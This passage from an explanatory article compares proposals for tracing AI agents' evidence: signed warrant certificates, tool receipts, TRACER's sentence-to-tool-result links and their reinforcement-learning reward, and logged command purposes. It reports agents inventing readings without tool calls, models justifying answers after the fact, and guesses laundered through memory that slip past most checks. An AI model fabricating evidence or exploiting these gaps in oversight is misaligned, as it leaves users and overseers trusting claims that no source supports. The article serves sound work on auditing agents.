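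Bondar checked this loop in a formal model, but the draft reports no working system. The signatures should take less than a millisecond per query. Bondar expects the total overhead to be negligible, based on a comparison with a Linux security system that tracked the origin of data across a whole computer with a 2.7% slowdown. Persuading thousands of data providers to undergo audits and manage keys would take far more work.

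The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts Bondar's draft as an independent, informational submission, not as a standard. It is dated 1 March 2026 and expired on 2 September 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared.

### Links from sentences to tool results

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to show its evidence sentence by sentence. Their system answers questions about images with the help of seven tools, including a text reader, a web search and a calculator. With each sentence, the model writes a record that identifies a tool call, the relevant part of its result, and one of three relations:

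| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | the sentence repeats the result | the text reader returns "Yamaha", and the answer reports that the sign reads "Yamaha" |
| Compression | the sentence shortens the result | a long description becomes "a Yamaha motorcycle" |
| Inference | the sentence combines or calculates from results | the maker's name and a search result give the year it entered racing |

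A link is valid if the call happened, the cited text came from its result, and the relation is right. Yu and colleagues built this into the reward for reinforcement learning:

```
reward = correct × traceable × (1 + 0.5 × share of tool calls cited)
```

`Correct` and `traceable` are each 0 or 1. A correct answer that cites three of its four tool calls scores 1.375 if every link is valid and 0 if any link is invented. The last term discourages calls that contribute nothing to the answer.

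They trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, and tested them on 2,550 new questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Answers with every link valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.6% | 5,580 | not applicable |
| Examples of tool use | 70.9% | 4,949 | not applicable |
| Examples of tool use with links | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |

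The final version beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools by 23.8 percentage points, but Gemini wasn't trained on this set of questions. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, where adding links raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut tool calls by 18%. The researchers don't report results for a version trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers, so the links may not account for all of the later gain.

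Removing the `traceable` term from the reward lowered the share of fully traceable answers from 93.6% to 91.7%. Removing the term for cited calls lowered it further, to 87.3%. Only valid links count as citations, so this term also rewards good evidence.

In one example, the model called the text reader while working out who made a motorcycle, but none of its sentences cited the result. A log of tool calls would have suggested that the call was part of the argument. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid link doesn't show that the model relied on the evidence when it produced the sentence. The trained model may also have partly learned to justify an answer well, because a model wrote the example explanations in its training data with the correct answer already in the prompt, then attached supporting passages.

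Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the links were valid. Ordinary code could check that a tool call happened and that a quotation matches the call's result, as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor does for figures. Deciding whether an inference follows from the evidence is harder to automate.

The links also go back only as far as the tool result. Of the 24,239 quotations in the full dataset, 8,463 (about a third) came from the tool that describes whole images, so they repeat text that a vision model probably wrote. If the vision model's description included a Yamaha badge that wasn't in the photograph, the sentence could quote it exactly and pass every check. To catch the error, an auditor would need the image as well as the link.

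### Who makes the record, and who could change it

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents' evidence and actions. It classifies each recorded connection by its origin. A connection is *instrumented* if the harness recorded it as the agent ran, *inferred* if a person or model judged it later, and *declared* if the agent reported it. The survey separately classifies records by whether they are only logged, would show tampering, or have been attested to by someone.

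A tool receipt is recorded by instrumentation and protected against tampering, but the model declares the tags on its claims itself. Warrant certificates add an outside party's attestation to the record of a call. TRACER's links are also declared at first, and a second model then judges them by inference. That judgment could be wrong, as Anthropic's separate evaluator was when it found faults but judged them acceptable.

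A log can record that a result entered the context before the agent wrote a sentence, but even with more detailed logging, someone has to judge whether the result supports the sentence. To test whether the result influenced the agent, a developer can remove it, run the agent again and see what changes. Influence is different from support, since a false note in memory may cause an action without justifying it. The survey recommends spending an audit budget on such reruns and on careful human judgement, rather than on logging every token.

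A harness can also require the model to give a purpose for each command. The command shell could block every command until the model has selected a purpose from a short list, such as gathering information, changing a file or testing a hypothesis, and given a reason. Only the model can supply the purpose, because the same test command might be an attempt to find a bug or a final check on finished work. Code can then catch some contradictions, such as a file deletion labelled "gathering information". A reviewer may also notice a misunderstanding in the stated reason before it causes damage.

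The reason a model gives for running a command is also model output. If the model writes that it is running a command "to confirm the fix works", and a later step treats that sentence as confirmation, the model's own text is being used as evidence for its claim. Confirmation has to come from the command's result.

### What each proposal catches and costs

The proposals differ most clearly on claims that look alike in the context but have different origins.

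| Problem | Tool labels | Receipts | Certificates | Sentence links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a temperature without calling a tool | no | yes | no | yes |
| Another model's opinion returns as a tool result | yes | no | usually | no |
| The agent's own guess returns from a database | no | no | only with an added remedy | no |
| A broken thermometer returns a false reading | no | no | no | no |

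Each "yes" means the design includes the check, though the check can still fail in practice. Certificates don't catch the invented temperature because they control what enters the context, not what the agent writes afterwards.

Most of the checks miss a guess that an agent saved to a database and later retrieved, because they look at one step at a time. To catch it, a system would have to record where the guess came from when the agent saves it and keep that record attached when another step reads it. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the source, author, time, supporting evidence and later changes with every memory. Most of the memory systems they reviewed store and retrieve notes well enough, but none fully supports resolving conflicts between notes or checking a note against its evidence.

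| Proposal | Added cost in use | Work needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool labels | almost none | a developer classifies every tool |
| Tool receipts | about 12 ms per response, or 200–500 ms more to recheck an outside agent's work | code to extract facts from each tool's results |
| Warrant certificates | under 1 ms per query for signatures, by estimate | audits and keys for every data source |
| TRACER's links | extra text with every sentence | retraining the model |
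| Stated purposes | extra text with every command | a change to the command tool |

Receipts look like the easiest of the more protective options to adopt, because a harness maker can add them without help from data providers or model developers. Receipts and labels for tools that call a model would together cover the first two problems in the earlier table. The paper on receipts announces an open-source implementation, and Bondar's draft describes where certificates could connect to LangChain, MCP and the tool interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither is evidence that receipts or certificates are in use.

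As of December 2026, no maker of a production harness seems to have announced support for any of these proposals. Likewise, none of the tracing system descriptions compared in the survey mentions signatures, protection against tampering or attestation. The survey is limited evidence, because the researchers found their sources by following citations from 15 starting works and warn that others may exist.

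Production harnesses already keep some of the necessary records. Codex attaches an identifier to each call and its result, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores a complete log outside the context. Both come close to level 1 in Bondar's scheme, which requires a log of sources and responses but no signatures. A harness maker could build receipts from such a log, but would still need a program to compare the log with the agent's answer before the user reads it.
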